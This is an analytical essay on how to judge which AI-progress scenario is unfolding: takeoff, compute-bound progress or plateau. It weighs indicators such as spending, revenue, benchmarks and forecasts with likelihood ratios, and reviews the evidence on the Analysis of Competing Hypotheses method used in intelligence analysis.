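There is no agreed way to judge the remaining two signposts. Newman didn't define a breakthrough, so a strict judge might count only the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and reasoning models in the past decade, while a generous one might count several more. The other signpost concerns progress on questions without clear answers. Julius Simonelli, who reviewed a draft, asked how anyone could know that models weren't improving at these questions when performance on them is so hard to measure.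 Newman replied that he was relying on general impressions, OpenAI's own description of its model and benchmarks he only vaguely remembered.

Newman set a deadline for the fast scenario, expecting major progress on many of these factors in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. Actual progress fell between his two scenarios. AI handled longer tasks than the slow scenario allowed but was less adaptable than the fast one required. He wrote the scenarios as the slowest and fastest courses he could defend, so neither includes a probability for outcomes between them.

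### Objections from Newman's readers

Newman thought the most important question was how far AI speeds up AI research, but he left it off his public list because outsiders might not be able to see the speedup. One commenter proposed a milestone for it, which was that AI would make a company's researchers as productive as if they all worked ten times faster. He thought this was about 20% likely by January 2027. But he suspected that reaching the milestone wouldn't change Newman's mind, since it might not require a breakthrough of the kind on Newman's list.

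Another commenter replied that compute, not the supply of programmers, limits experiments. He argued that methods that work in small tests often fail in large ones, that the machines already run around the clock, and that AI engineers would use up hardware the experiments need. He expected a twofold speed-up at most. The first commenter answered that his milestone measured research labour, so a company could reach it even if scarce compute kept overall progress slow.

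That answer makes the milestone clearer but less useful for distinguishing the scenarios. A tenfold gain in labour is consistent with both compute-bound progress and takeoff, and only a matching gain in the pace of progress would tell them apart. Before the exchange, each side could have taken "AI makes research ten times faster" to describe its own scenario.

A number and a date don't guarantee that an indicator will discriminate between scenarios either. *Five Hinge-Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty* proposes bets between people with short and long timelines. Under one of them, software alone must be accelerating progress if the fastest training runs in mid-2027 take a quarter as long as equally large runs did eighteen months earlier, without a new generation of chips. A reader pointed out that a company could cut the time by three quarters just by using a larger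 cluster. The bet is easy to settle, but someone who thinks compute limits progress might also expect the shorter runs.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains dated numbers, so AI Futures Project, which wrote it, could check them. For each quantitative prediction about 2025, the group estimated a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. Averaging by category gave between 0.58 and 0.66, which the graders summarise as roughly 65%. The 15 individual predictions had a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, but seven concerned compute, and the graders averaged by category so that one subject wouldn't dominate.

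The results varied widely. In the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025; the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's time horizon (at 80% reliability) grew 1.04 times as fast as on a central path from the authors' forecasting model, but 0.66 times as fast as on the path they originally published, which contained an error, so even a numerical scenario can leave room for dispute about which number it predicted.

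The weakest result was for uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI software research. Newman took the 17% score as a sign that the most important part of the forecast was far behind. The AI Futures Project explains that its starting estimate was too high because METR had not yet published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, added in a 2026 exchange on Newman's newsletter, Second Thoughts, that uplift had grown at about the expected rate from a lower starting point.

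Later readings were higher for some measures. Kokotajlo reported in the same exchange that the leading companies' revenue had exceeded what the story predicted. Lifland added that valuations, which had moved at 44% of the predicted pace at the time of the grading, were now about on trend.

A pace of 65% compares progress only with *AI 2027*'s own predictions. Favouring one scenario over another requires a rival prediction as well. Suppose believers in an early takeoff had expected a pace of 100%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. If their rivals had expected 60% with the same spread, a result of 65% would favour the rivals by about 2.6 to 1. If the rivals had instead expected 20%, the same result would favour the early takeoff by about 1.9 to 1.

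The graders use the result to revise the story's dates. At 65% of the original pace, the takeoff set for 2027 in the story would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, they get mid-2028 to mid-2030. This is a sensible way to revise a timetable, but it assumes that the takeoff will happen. A rival forecaster who expects research to hit a limit before then could accept every number in the grading.

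### When the rivals' predictions part

The best-known rival view comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* appeared in the same month as *AI 2027*. They expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In November 2025 they and three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

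Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest commitments there concern distant events. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They accept that their view will have failed if, within the next decade, someone develops and deploys "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Elsewhere they have granted that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They also argue that advanced AI will spread slowly, perhaps over decades. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, but nobody can observe how fast advanced AI spreads until it exists.

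For the next few years, the two groups predict much the same things. Both think AI may saturate most current benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. Both think strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, although *AI 2027* only barely agrees. Both also think that automating part of AI research speeds up the whole without transforming it, because the remaining parts hold it back. The rising share of AI-written code therefore doesn't help distinguish between this pair either.

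At a two-day workshop in July 2025, participants from both sides looked for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed and, to their surprise, found none. They do interpret some readings differently. *AI 2027* treats RE-Bench scores as important evidence of how close AI is to automating research, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that benchmark scores show how easily AI could take over the real work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that people with long timelines don't necessarily expect slower gains on benchmarks, because they may just think benchmarks mean less.

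If two scenarios give every indicator reading the same probability until some date, each likelihood ratio before that date is exactly 1, so adding more indicators doesn't help tell the scenarios apart. Newman wrote on Second Thoughts that the explosive and the more cautious views "do not diverge" until strong AGI. Lifland objected that this would mean no evidence at all before then, and Newman changed the sentence to say that they do not diverge *much*. Lifland expects useful evidence to appear earlier, but worries that people won't change their minds because none of it will be obvious.

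Some of that evidence will come from waiting. In the joint statement, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI is 2030 and Lifland's is 2035. Kokotajlo thus gave roughly even odds that strong AGI won't arrive by the end of 2030, while Narayanan and Kapoor considered that nearly certain. If it hasn't arrived by then, the odds should shift towards Narayanan and Kapoor's view by a factor of about 2. The same test of Lifland's forecast takes until 2035.

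Comparing only forecasters' most likely outcomes can hide disagreement between them. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) lists a sceptic's predictions for the end of 2027, including that AI will still not be improving itself in any meaningful way. An *AI 2027* author replied in the comments that he agreed with most of the list in the median case, because the published story had been roughly his 80th percentile for speed. He and the sceptic might still assign very different probabilities to a fast outcome, and a likelihood ratio is calculated from those probabilities.

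The joint statement describes a shared effort to develop metrics that would distinguish its two futures in advance. A reply under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) names three candidates: a METR trend that is "very obviously" accelerating, a solid series of uplift measurements and, less confidently, revenue from AI coding that looks set to pass the combined income of all software engineers. The reply gives no threshold for the first two and no date for any.

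### A test for a scenario statement

A scenario statement is usable if a stranger can answer these questions from the text alone:

- Which quantity will someone read, from what source, and on what date?
- What probability does the scenario give to each range of readings, and what does a named rival give?
- Which delays and exceptions do those probabilities already include?
- From what date do the two sets of probabilities differ?

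The following example, which uses invented numbers, would be precise enough. On 31 December 2028, Epoch AI's published data will show how far the best ECI score rose during the year. The probabilities, which first differ in 2028, account for the chance of new regulation, a war or a pause by the companies.

| Gain during 2028 | Takeoff | Compute-bound | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 points | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
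| 10 to 20 points | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Over 20 points | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

A gain of 15 points would favour compute-bound progress over takeoff by 2.5 to 1. People who expect takeoff couldn't dismiss that evidence by pointing to a new regulation, because they had already allowed for one when they gave this result a probability of 0.30.

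## Which popular measures of AI progress fit every scenario?

People who argue about AI in public cite benchmark records, data-centre spending, company revenue, user numbers, AI's share of new code, falling prices and the forecasts of prominent people, but they seldom say how likely each reading would be under each scenario. The next table gives these probabilities, which are judgments rather than estimates from data. Each is the chance of such a reading by late 2026 if that scenario is under way or about to begin.

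| Reading | Takeoff (T) | Compute-bound (C) | Plateau (P) | T/C | T/P | C/P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models saturate a very hard benchmark | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Capital spending grows by over half in a year | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Leading developers' revenue more than doubles in a year | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Over a third of large firms use AI | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
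| AI writes most of a leading developer's code | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Token prices fall | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| A senior insider predicts self-building AI by 2028 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

No ratio exceeds 1.5. If the seven readings were independent, they would together multiply the odds of takeoff over a plateau by 3.7, but the odds of takeoff over compute-bound progress by only 1.5. They aren't independent, because optimistic forecasts attract investment, which pays for the models that set benchmark records. Both figures are therefore probably too high.

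### Spending and revenue

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Together they plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year.

Rapid growth in AI spending is consistent with hardware-driven progress, a software-driven takeoff and the early part of a plateau. If hardware sets the pace of progress, investors have an obvious reason to pay for more of it. A software-driven takeoff doesn't need more hardware, but companies would still want it because better algorithms make every chip more useful. A plateau, by definition, begins while investment continues.

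Spending could also continue for some time after progress stalled. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI developers' budgets depend mostly on investors' expectations, not on current revenue. Long contracts add to the delay. Anthropic has disclosed about $895 billion in commitments for computing capacity, with only about $70 billion due within a year (News, *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut*, 2026). Some funders also sell to the companies they fund. Seven technology companies, including Google and the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares, and several of them could gain from its demand for chips and cloud services (Observer, *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO*, 2026).

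Small changes in spending plans are easy to misread as changes in confidence. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion in October, which Fitzgerald attributes to late deliveries of capacity from other firms.

Revenue has grown even faster than spending. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue as $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI, but notes that the two companies have calculated revenue differently.

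Sales can keep growing for years after capability stalls, because many potential customers have not yet adopted existing models. A takeoff, meanwhile, might not be visible in sales. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which customers pay for. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones didn't. A company in that position might also prefer to use its chips for research instead of renting them out.

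One company's revenue also depends on its share of the market. OpenAI's annualised revenue, a projection of recent sales over a full year, was $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) cites sources who largely blamed the poor reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October, to $81 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*, so OpenAI's revenue alone might misleadingly suggest a plateau.

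Losses are no better as an indicator. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Its operating loss was $693 million, and most of the net loss was an accounting charge that arose because the company had become more valuable.

### Measures with a ceiling

The most publicized benchmark record of 2026 was probably GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which QbitAI reported in September. Researchers usually make a benchmark slightly too hard for the best current models, because a test that every model fails can't rank them. A year or two of ordinary progress is then enough to saturate it. Compute-bound progress would be fast enough to do this, and a plateau starting in 2027 would come too late to prevent it.

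Optimists and sceptics can also each cite a benchmark that supports their view. Cunningham and colleagues describe mixed results on tests of AI research, where models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem but solve few complex debugging problems.

The share of code written by AI used to be more informative than it is now. A takeoff requires AI to do most research work, so a share stuck at 10% would have been strong evidence that no takeoff was close. Anthropic's share is already over 80%, so it can rise by at most another 20 points.

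The share is also a poor measure of speed. If writing code takes up 30% of a researcher's time, automating all of it would make the researcher at most 1.43 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite a related measure that has no ceiling, the number of lines of code each Anthropic engineer adds per day, which rose eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But a longer program isn't necessarily a better one, and the engineers probably also had much more hardware by the end of that period. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, by an estimate in the same paper.

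### Adoption lags and depends on the question

ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers in November 2026, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. A service of that size can keep growing while AI progress plateaus, by reaching more countries and age groups. It can also grow at its usual rate during a takeoff that happens inside a few companies.

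Surveys of firms give very different levels of adoption:

- 41% of US firms with at least 250 staff had recently used AI in some business function, in the Census Bureau data of October 2026 that Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, charted.
- 69% of firms in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia use AI, according to the executives whom Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed.
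- 86% of small businesses use it in a Goldman Sachs survey, as The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports, but all of them had attended the bank's own training programme.

A survey's wording matters as much as its sample. Until late 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services. In November it broadened the question to any business function, and the new series started at a higher rate. Anyone who joined the two series would see a sudden acceleration that never happened. Two months before the change, a chart by Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, had appeared to show that large companies were using AI less. When results depend this much on who runs the survey and who answers it, measurement error pulls their likelihood ratios towards 1.

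Effects on the economy arrive later still. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. This fits both a plateau and a takeoff about to begin, because firms need years to reorganise around a new tool. A takeoff as fast as Chan and colleagues estimate would be well advanced before a survey question about the past three years captured most of it.

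### Falling prices

Developers charge for their models by the token. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in October 2026 at half the price of two of its other models. The Straits Times describes the company's price cuts as aggressive.

Prices would fall in every scenario, but for different reasons. A takeoff would quickly reduce the compute needed for a given task. Under compute-bound progress, cheaper hardware and steady gains in inference efficiency would lower prices, although a chip shortage could slow the decline. In a plateau, rival companies' models would become hard to tell apart, and competition might cut prices fastest. The table therefore gives a ratio slightly below 1 for compute-bound progress over a plateau.

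A price also reflects how much profit a company wants to make. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter was −109%, so it lost more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue. Some of that loss comes from research spending, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI sells tokens below cost. But a company with patient investors can lower its prices without becoming more efficient.

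### Forecasts and other claims by interested parties

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with forecasts from an August 2025 pilot study by METR. In that study, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective compute (compute adjusted for algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests, gave 8%.

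Both numbers are weak evidence. Outside forecasters mostly respond to public information such as benchmark results, so adding their forecasts to those results would count the same evidence twice. An insider may know more, but may also have reasons to predict rapid progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as making recursive self-improvement its core business plan. We expect an executive with that plan to call it feasible in all three scenarios. Even if Clark is right, his prediction doesn't separate takeoff from compute-bound progress, since an AI that can build its successor might still have to wait for hardware.

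Forecasts can also vary with the forecaster's role. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to increase employment by 0.5%.

Revenue figures reported before a company publishes its accounts need similar caution. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. The figure later reported for that time was about $50 billion. The two reports may have used different definitions, but someone who updated on the first would have had to reverse much of that update. An admission against a company's interest deserves more weight, because the company would have little reason to make it unless it were true.

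### Sharper versions of the same measures

A weak measure often becomes useful when we adjust it for other possible causes of the change. For benchmark progress, the main one is compute. Cunningham and colleagues compared models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index with their training compute and found that scores rose by about 4.5 points per doubling. If training compute quadruples in a year, the added compute should account for about 9 points. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, which would leave about 5 for better algorithms and data.

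The other rows in this table are hypothetical years.

| Growth in training compute | Gain in ECI | Due to added compute | Remainder | Scenario favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 14 | 9 | 5 | None (recent pattern) |
| 2-fold | 14 | 4.5 | 9.5 | Takeoff |
| 2-fold | 7 | 4.5 | 2.5 | Compute-bound |
| 4-fold | 3 | 9 | −6 | Plateau |

The gain is 14 points in both of the first two rows, but in the second row software makes up for slower growth in compute. A believer in compute-bound progress would predict a gain of 7 points after compute growth slowed, though that gain could be mistaken for the start of a plateau. The data are limited because little information exists about the training compute of models released since 2024. Some algorithmic improvements may also work only at large scale, in which case the contributions of compute and software can't be separated cleanly.

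Research output per researcher, at constant compute, would be a better measure than code share. Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment in which a company randomly varies the labour and experimental compute each team gets. An easier version is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone nearly doubled progress, compute would not be the bottleneck and takeoff would become more likely. If it added almost nothing, compute-bound progress would become more likely.

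The paper also includes a rough calculation from existing data. In its model, acceleration sustains itself if one more ECI point makes research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, after a period in which its models had gained 16 points, which works out to about 9% per point. According to the paper, the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, which would put the true value further below the threshold, but the return per point has also been rising. The trend in the return per point is much better evidence about takeoff than the share of code written by AI, although self-reports are a poor way to measure it.

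Revenue is more informative when compared with a forecast. OpenAI's $50 billion was nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter, but that outlook was not a prediction under any one of the three scenarios, so we can't turn the shortfall into a likelihood ratio. To do that, we would need a separate forecast for each scenario. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the forecasts for OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at the end of 2027 were $500 billion under takeoff, $350 billion under compute-bound progress and $200 billion under a plateau, each with a typical error of a factor of 1.6. A result of $200 billion would favour a plateau over compute-bound progress by 2 to 1, while a result of $500 billion would favour takeoff over compute-bound progress by only 1.3 to 1. Revenue therefore helps to detect a plateau, but it is a poor way to detect takeoff even with a forecast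 for each scenario.

### When a weak measure becomes strong

An indicator that usually fits every scenario may still help distinguish between them when its reading is unusual. For instance, rising prices for the same level of capability would suggest that demand was outrunning the supply of hardware. That would be hard to explain in a plateau, where competition should push prices down.

A collapse in capital spending would be more dramatic. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027. If a plateau had begun, we might give a 25% chance that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta would instead spend less than $500 billion together, about a third below their 2026 plans, because investors would eventually stop paying for models that barely improved. The chance might be 4% under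 compute-bound progress and 2% under takeoff. The collapse would then favour a plateau over compute-bound progress by about 6 to 1 and, with the priors from the earlier worked example, raise the probability of a plateau from 0.2 to 0.66. But the chance of seeing it is only about 8%, so its expected information is 0.06 bits, hardly more than the easy benchmark provides in the same example.

The figure is as high as 4% because companies can run short of money while their models are still improving. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after paying for their operations and investments in the third quarter of 2025, and a shortfall of $45.2 billion a year later. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that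 Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost nearly $500 billion in market value in one day after reporting slower advertising growth, even as it kept its spending plan. If lenders and shareholders lost patience, spending could fall for reasons unrelated to capability.

The order of events would help distinguish the two explanations. In a plateau, capability gains would shrink while spending was still growing, and investors would leave afterwards. If spending fell first and capability gains shrank a year or so later, that would be evidence for compute-bound progress, because the slowdown would have followed the loss of hardware.

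## Does a matrix of competing hypotheses help?

Many intelligence agencies teach analysts to compare explanations in a table, usually without probabilities. The best-known method is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Heuer designed for especially difficult problems. Such techniques spread after the September 11 attacks and the invasion of Iraq, which investigators blamed partly on intelligence failures. A 2004 US law made them compulsory in intelligence work.

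### Heuer's eight steps

*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out the method as follows:

1. List the possible hypotheses, ideally with a group of people who think differently. Keep any that nobody has disproved, even if nothing yet supports them. More than seven may be unmanageable.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one. Include your own assumptions, and anything you would expect to see but haven't.
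3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and mark it as consistent, inconsistent or irrelevant under each hypothesis.
4. Reword, add or merge hypotheses where necessary. Delete the items that don't discriminate between them, but keep a separate record of those items.
5. Work down the columns and rank the hypotheses. The one with the fewest "inconsistent" marks is probably the most likely.
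6. Check whether the ranking would change if the few decisive items were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not only the favourite.
8. Name future observations that would change the assessment.

In his example, Heuer uses invented evidence to assess whether Iraq would retaliate after the US bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. He marks a public statement by Saddam Hussein as consistent with every answer, because Saddam might say one thing and do another. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents do discriminate between the answers, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning to retaliate.

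In step 5, the analyst ignores supporting evidence. Heuer argues that any amount of it might also fit a rival hypothesis, whereas one contradictory item may be enough to reject a hypothesis. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, suspect that this misapplies the philosopher Karl Popper's ideas about universal claims. A single black swan refutes "all swans are white", but a single observation seldom refutes a claim about a particular event. The three AI futures are claims about particular events. For example, a year of slow progress would be surprising during a takeoff, but not impossible.

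### The Indicators Validator

ACH deals mainly with evidence the analyst already has. For signs that may appear later, Pherson Associates teaches a related technique called the Indicators Validator. The analyst lists mutually exclusive scenarios across the top of a table and indicators down the side. Under each scenario, she rates each indicator on a five-level scale from "highly likely to appear" to "highly unlikely to appear". She then moves the most diagnostic indicators to the top, drops those with few "unlikely" ratings, and checks that every scenario has enough indicators left. In the firm's sample table on attacks by the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, one indicator is rated highly likely if the group plans simultaneous suicide bombings and highly unlikely under the three other plans.

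The Validator uses the right measure, since a rating of how likely an indicator is to appear under a scenario is a rough likelihood. Its rule for dropping indicators is less reliable because, taken literally, it keeps indicators that are unlikely under every scenario, and these discriminate no better than those that are likely under every scenario.

The rule also drops indicators whose absence would be informative, such as the hard benchmark in the earlier worked example. An analyst using the Validator would rate a "yes" as "likely" or "highly likely" under all three scenarios and discard the benchmark, even though a "no" would more than double the probability of a plateau. Also rating each indicator's absence would help only a little. The chance of a "no" is 5% under takeoff and 30% under a plateau, but this sixfold difference might appear as just one step, from "highly unlikely" to "unlikely".

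### A matrix for the three futures

Suppose all four readings in the next table have occurred. Each cell gives an illustrative probability of a reading under a scenario, followed by the mark an ACH user might give it. C means consistent and I means inconsistent, which here covers any probability below 50%.

| Reading | Takeoff | Compute-bound | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models saturate a hard benchmark within a year | 0.95 C | 0.90 C | 0.70 C |
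| Algorithmic efficiency improves faster while experimental compute stays flat | 0.60 C | 0.10 I | 0.05 I |
| The best ECI score rises by 10 to 20 points in a year | 0.30 I | 0.75 C | 0.09 I |
| Rental prices of AI chips rise | 0.45 I | 0.55 C | 0.20 I |
| **Number of "inconsistent" marks** | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Probability by Bayes' rule** | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The count makes compute-bound progress the most likely scenario, but Bayes' rule makes takeoff about twice as likely as compute-bound progress. The calculation starts from equal probabilities and assumes that the readings are independent within each scenario. Takeoff still has the higher probability, 0.55 against 0.44, with the priors from the worked example, which favour compute-bound progress.

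The two methods disagree because a mark doesn't record how strong the evidence is. The efficiency reading favours takeoff over compute-bound progress by 6 to 1, while the chip prices favour compute-bound progress by only 1.2 to 1. Each adds one "inconsistent" mark, so the weak reading cancels the strong one, and the ECI reading then decides the ranking. Deleting the benchmark row, as step 4 requires, lowers the probability of takeoff only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.66.

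Newer versions of ACH also have a "highly inconsistent" mark, which counts double. Takeoff and compute-bound progress tie if the analyst uses this mark for chances of 10% or less, but compute-bound progress stays ahead if she uses it only for chances below 10%.

Mandel and colleagues describe three analysts who agree about the evidence but use the double mark differently. Five items weakly contradict hypothesis A, and three contradict hypothesis B more strongly. All three analysts give A a score of −5, but they give B −6, −5 and −3. The first should therefore rank A as more likely, the second should call it a tie, and the third should rank B as more likely. (The paper prints the first and third rankings the wrong way round, but its point stands.)

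Heuer anticipated part of this problem. He called the ranking rough because a plus or minus can't show degrees of inconsistency, and suggested that analysts might sometimes write a probability in each cell instead.

### A trial with 50 analysts

The matrix should at least prevent the common mistake of asking how well a piece of evidence fits one hypothesis without asking how well it fits the rival. Doherty and colleagues called this pseudodiagnosticity in 1979, after finding that people gathered data on only one hypothesis. The matrix has a cell for each piece of evidence under every hypothesis, so an empty cell would reveal the omission.

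Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. They randomly assigned half to use it after a half-day of training, and let the other half work as they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits were in each tribe, such as speaking a certain language or practising a religion. Assuming the traits are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that the man is a Conda, 31% a Dengo, 15% a Bango and 8% an Acanda.

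| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in a tribe's probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Average sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 12% | 52% |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the traits | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 60% | 4% |

The difference in average error could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). Random answers would have been off by 33 points. ACH clearly helped the analysts recognise which traits were useful, but this didn't make their probabilities more accurate. Analysts without ACH who judged usefulness better also gave better probabilities, but there was almost no such relationship among ACH users.

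*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the same analysts' written work. Only five of the 25 ACH users ranked the tribes by inconsistent evidence alone, and 19 counted consistent evidence too. Of the 25 untrained analysts, 16 drew a matrix without being told to. The trial therefore compared ACH as analysts actually use it with the untrained analysts' own methods, which often included a matrix.

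Following step 5 exactly would not have given the ACH users the right ranking. If we mark a trait as inconsistent whenever the man's answer has less than a 50% chance in that tribe, the Acanda, Bango and Conda get five marks each and the Dengo get seven. The most likely tribe therefore ties with the least likely, and the second most likely comes last. Deleting the two traits that are inconsistent with every tribe leaves the order unchanged. If we also count chances of 10% or less double, the Conda come first, but the other three tie. Dhami and colleagues also found tied ranks in 80% of the real ACH users' answers, compared with 19% of the untrained analysts' answers that gave a full ranking.

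The sample was small and inexperienced, and intelligence problems rarely come with exact percentages. Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no reason for ACH to work better on messier problems when it fails on an easy one. Their reply is good on the counting rule but weaker on step 1, because participants were given all four hypotheses and didn't have to think of a missing one.

### Other trials

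*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) used vaguer evidence, closer to what investigators see. The researchers asked 227 Canadian graduates whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. The evidence was a background check and two informants' reports, with labels such as "fairly reliable" and "possibly true". There was no right answer to check against, so the researchers asked each participant what probability each label conveyed, then checked whether the participant's conclusions agreed with those estimates.

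Participants who used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did no better than the others on any measure. They were slightly less consistent between pairs of cases that differed only in which suspect type the evidence favoured. They also showed a form of pseudodiagnosticity. A claim that a participant thought had a 50% chance of being true should have had no effect, but it moved the ACH scores about a third as much as a claim the participant considered certain.

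Both groups also drew much weaker conclusions than their own estimates implied. Their probabilities were on average 13 percentage points from 50%, whereas applying Bayes' rule to their estimates put them 33 points from 50%. This is the conservatism that Edwards found in the 1960s, and drawing up a matrix did not eliminate it.

Karvetski and Mandel also describe a 2020 experiment they ran with a colleague, in which ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated facts as independent evidence. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency. This is a serious weakness in using ACH with AI indicators, which often overlap.

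Studies of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, give ACH little more support:

- Whitesmith (2019), as Karvetski and Mandel report, found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived.
- Lehner and colleagues (2008), whose work Dhami and colleagues review, tested 24 people. ACH reduced the bias among those without experience in analysis but not among those with it, partly because the experienced group was less biased to begin with.
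- Convertino and colleagues (2008), in the same review, studied nine groups of three students. Every group used ACH, so the study couldn't show whether it helped.
- Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legaldecision-making*, gave 191 law students either an explanation of ACH or general information about biases, then let them choose questions about a criminal case. Both groups chose more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could incriminate him.

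The most favourable result comes from an older study, published in 2000 by the Joint Military Intelligence College. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one of its two experiments and had little effect in the other. Artner, Girven and Bruce cite the study in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a review for the research organisation RAND.

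### The case for the matrix

Heuer claimed that the matrix helps analysts consider unlikely hypotheses more fairly, leaves a record of their reasoning, and lets two people who disagree find the exact cell they disagree about. He never promised that it would produce correct answers. He also observed that analysts often become less confident after using it, which he considered appropriate when data are scarce.

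RAND's review gives some support to the claim about alternatives. Artner and colleagues read 29 CIA assessments, 14 papers from the National Intelligence Council and 20 other papers from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Only a minority visibly used structured techniques, but those papers generally considered a wider range of outcomes than the rest, which often assumed that current trends would continue.

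This is weak evidence for ACH itself. The reviewers found no papers that identifiably used ACH, though they acknowledge that analysts may have used it without saying so. The techniques they could identify were mostly alternative scenarios, with some brainstorming, indicator lists and checks of assumptions. They also judged the papers' quality without checking whether the forecasts came true, and authors who chose a structured technique may have been more thorough anyway.

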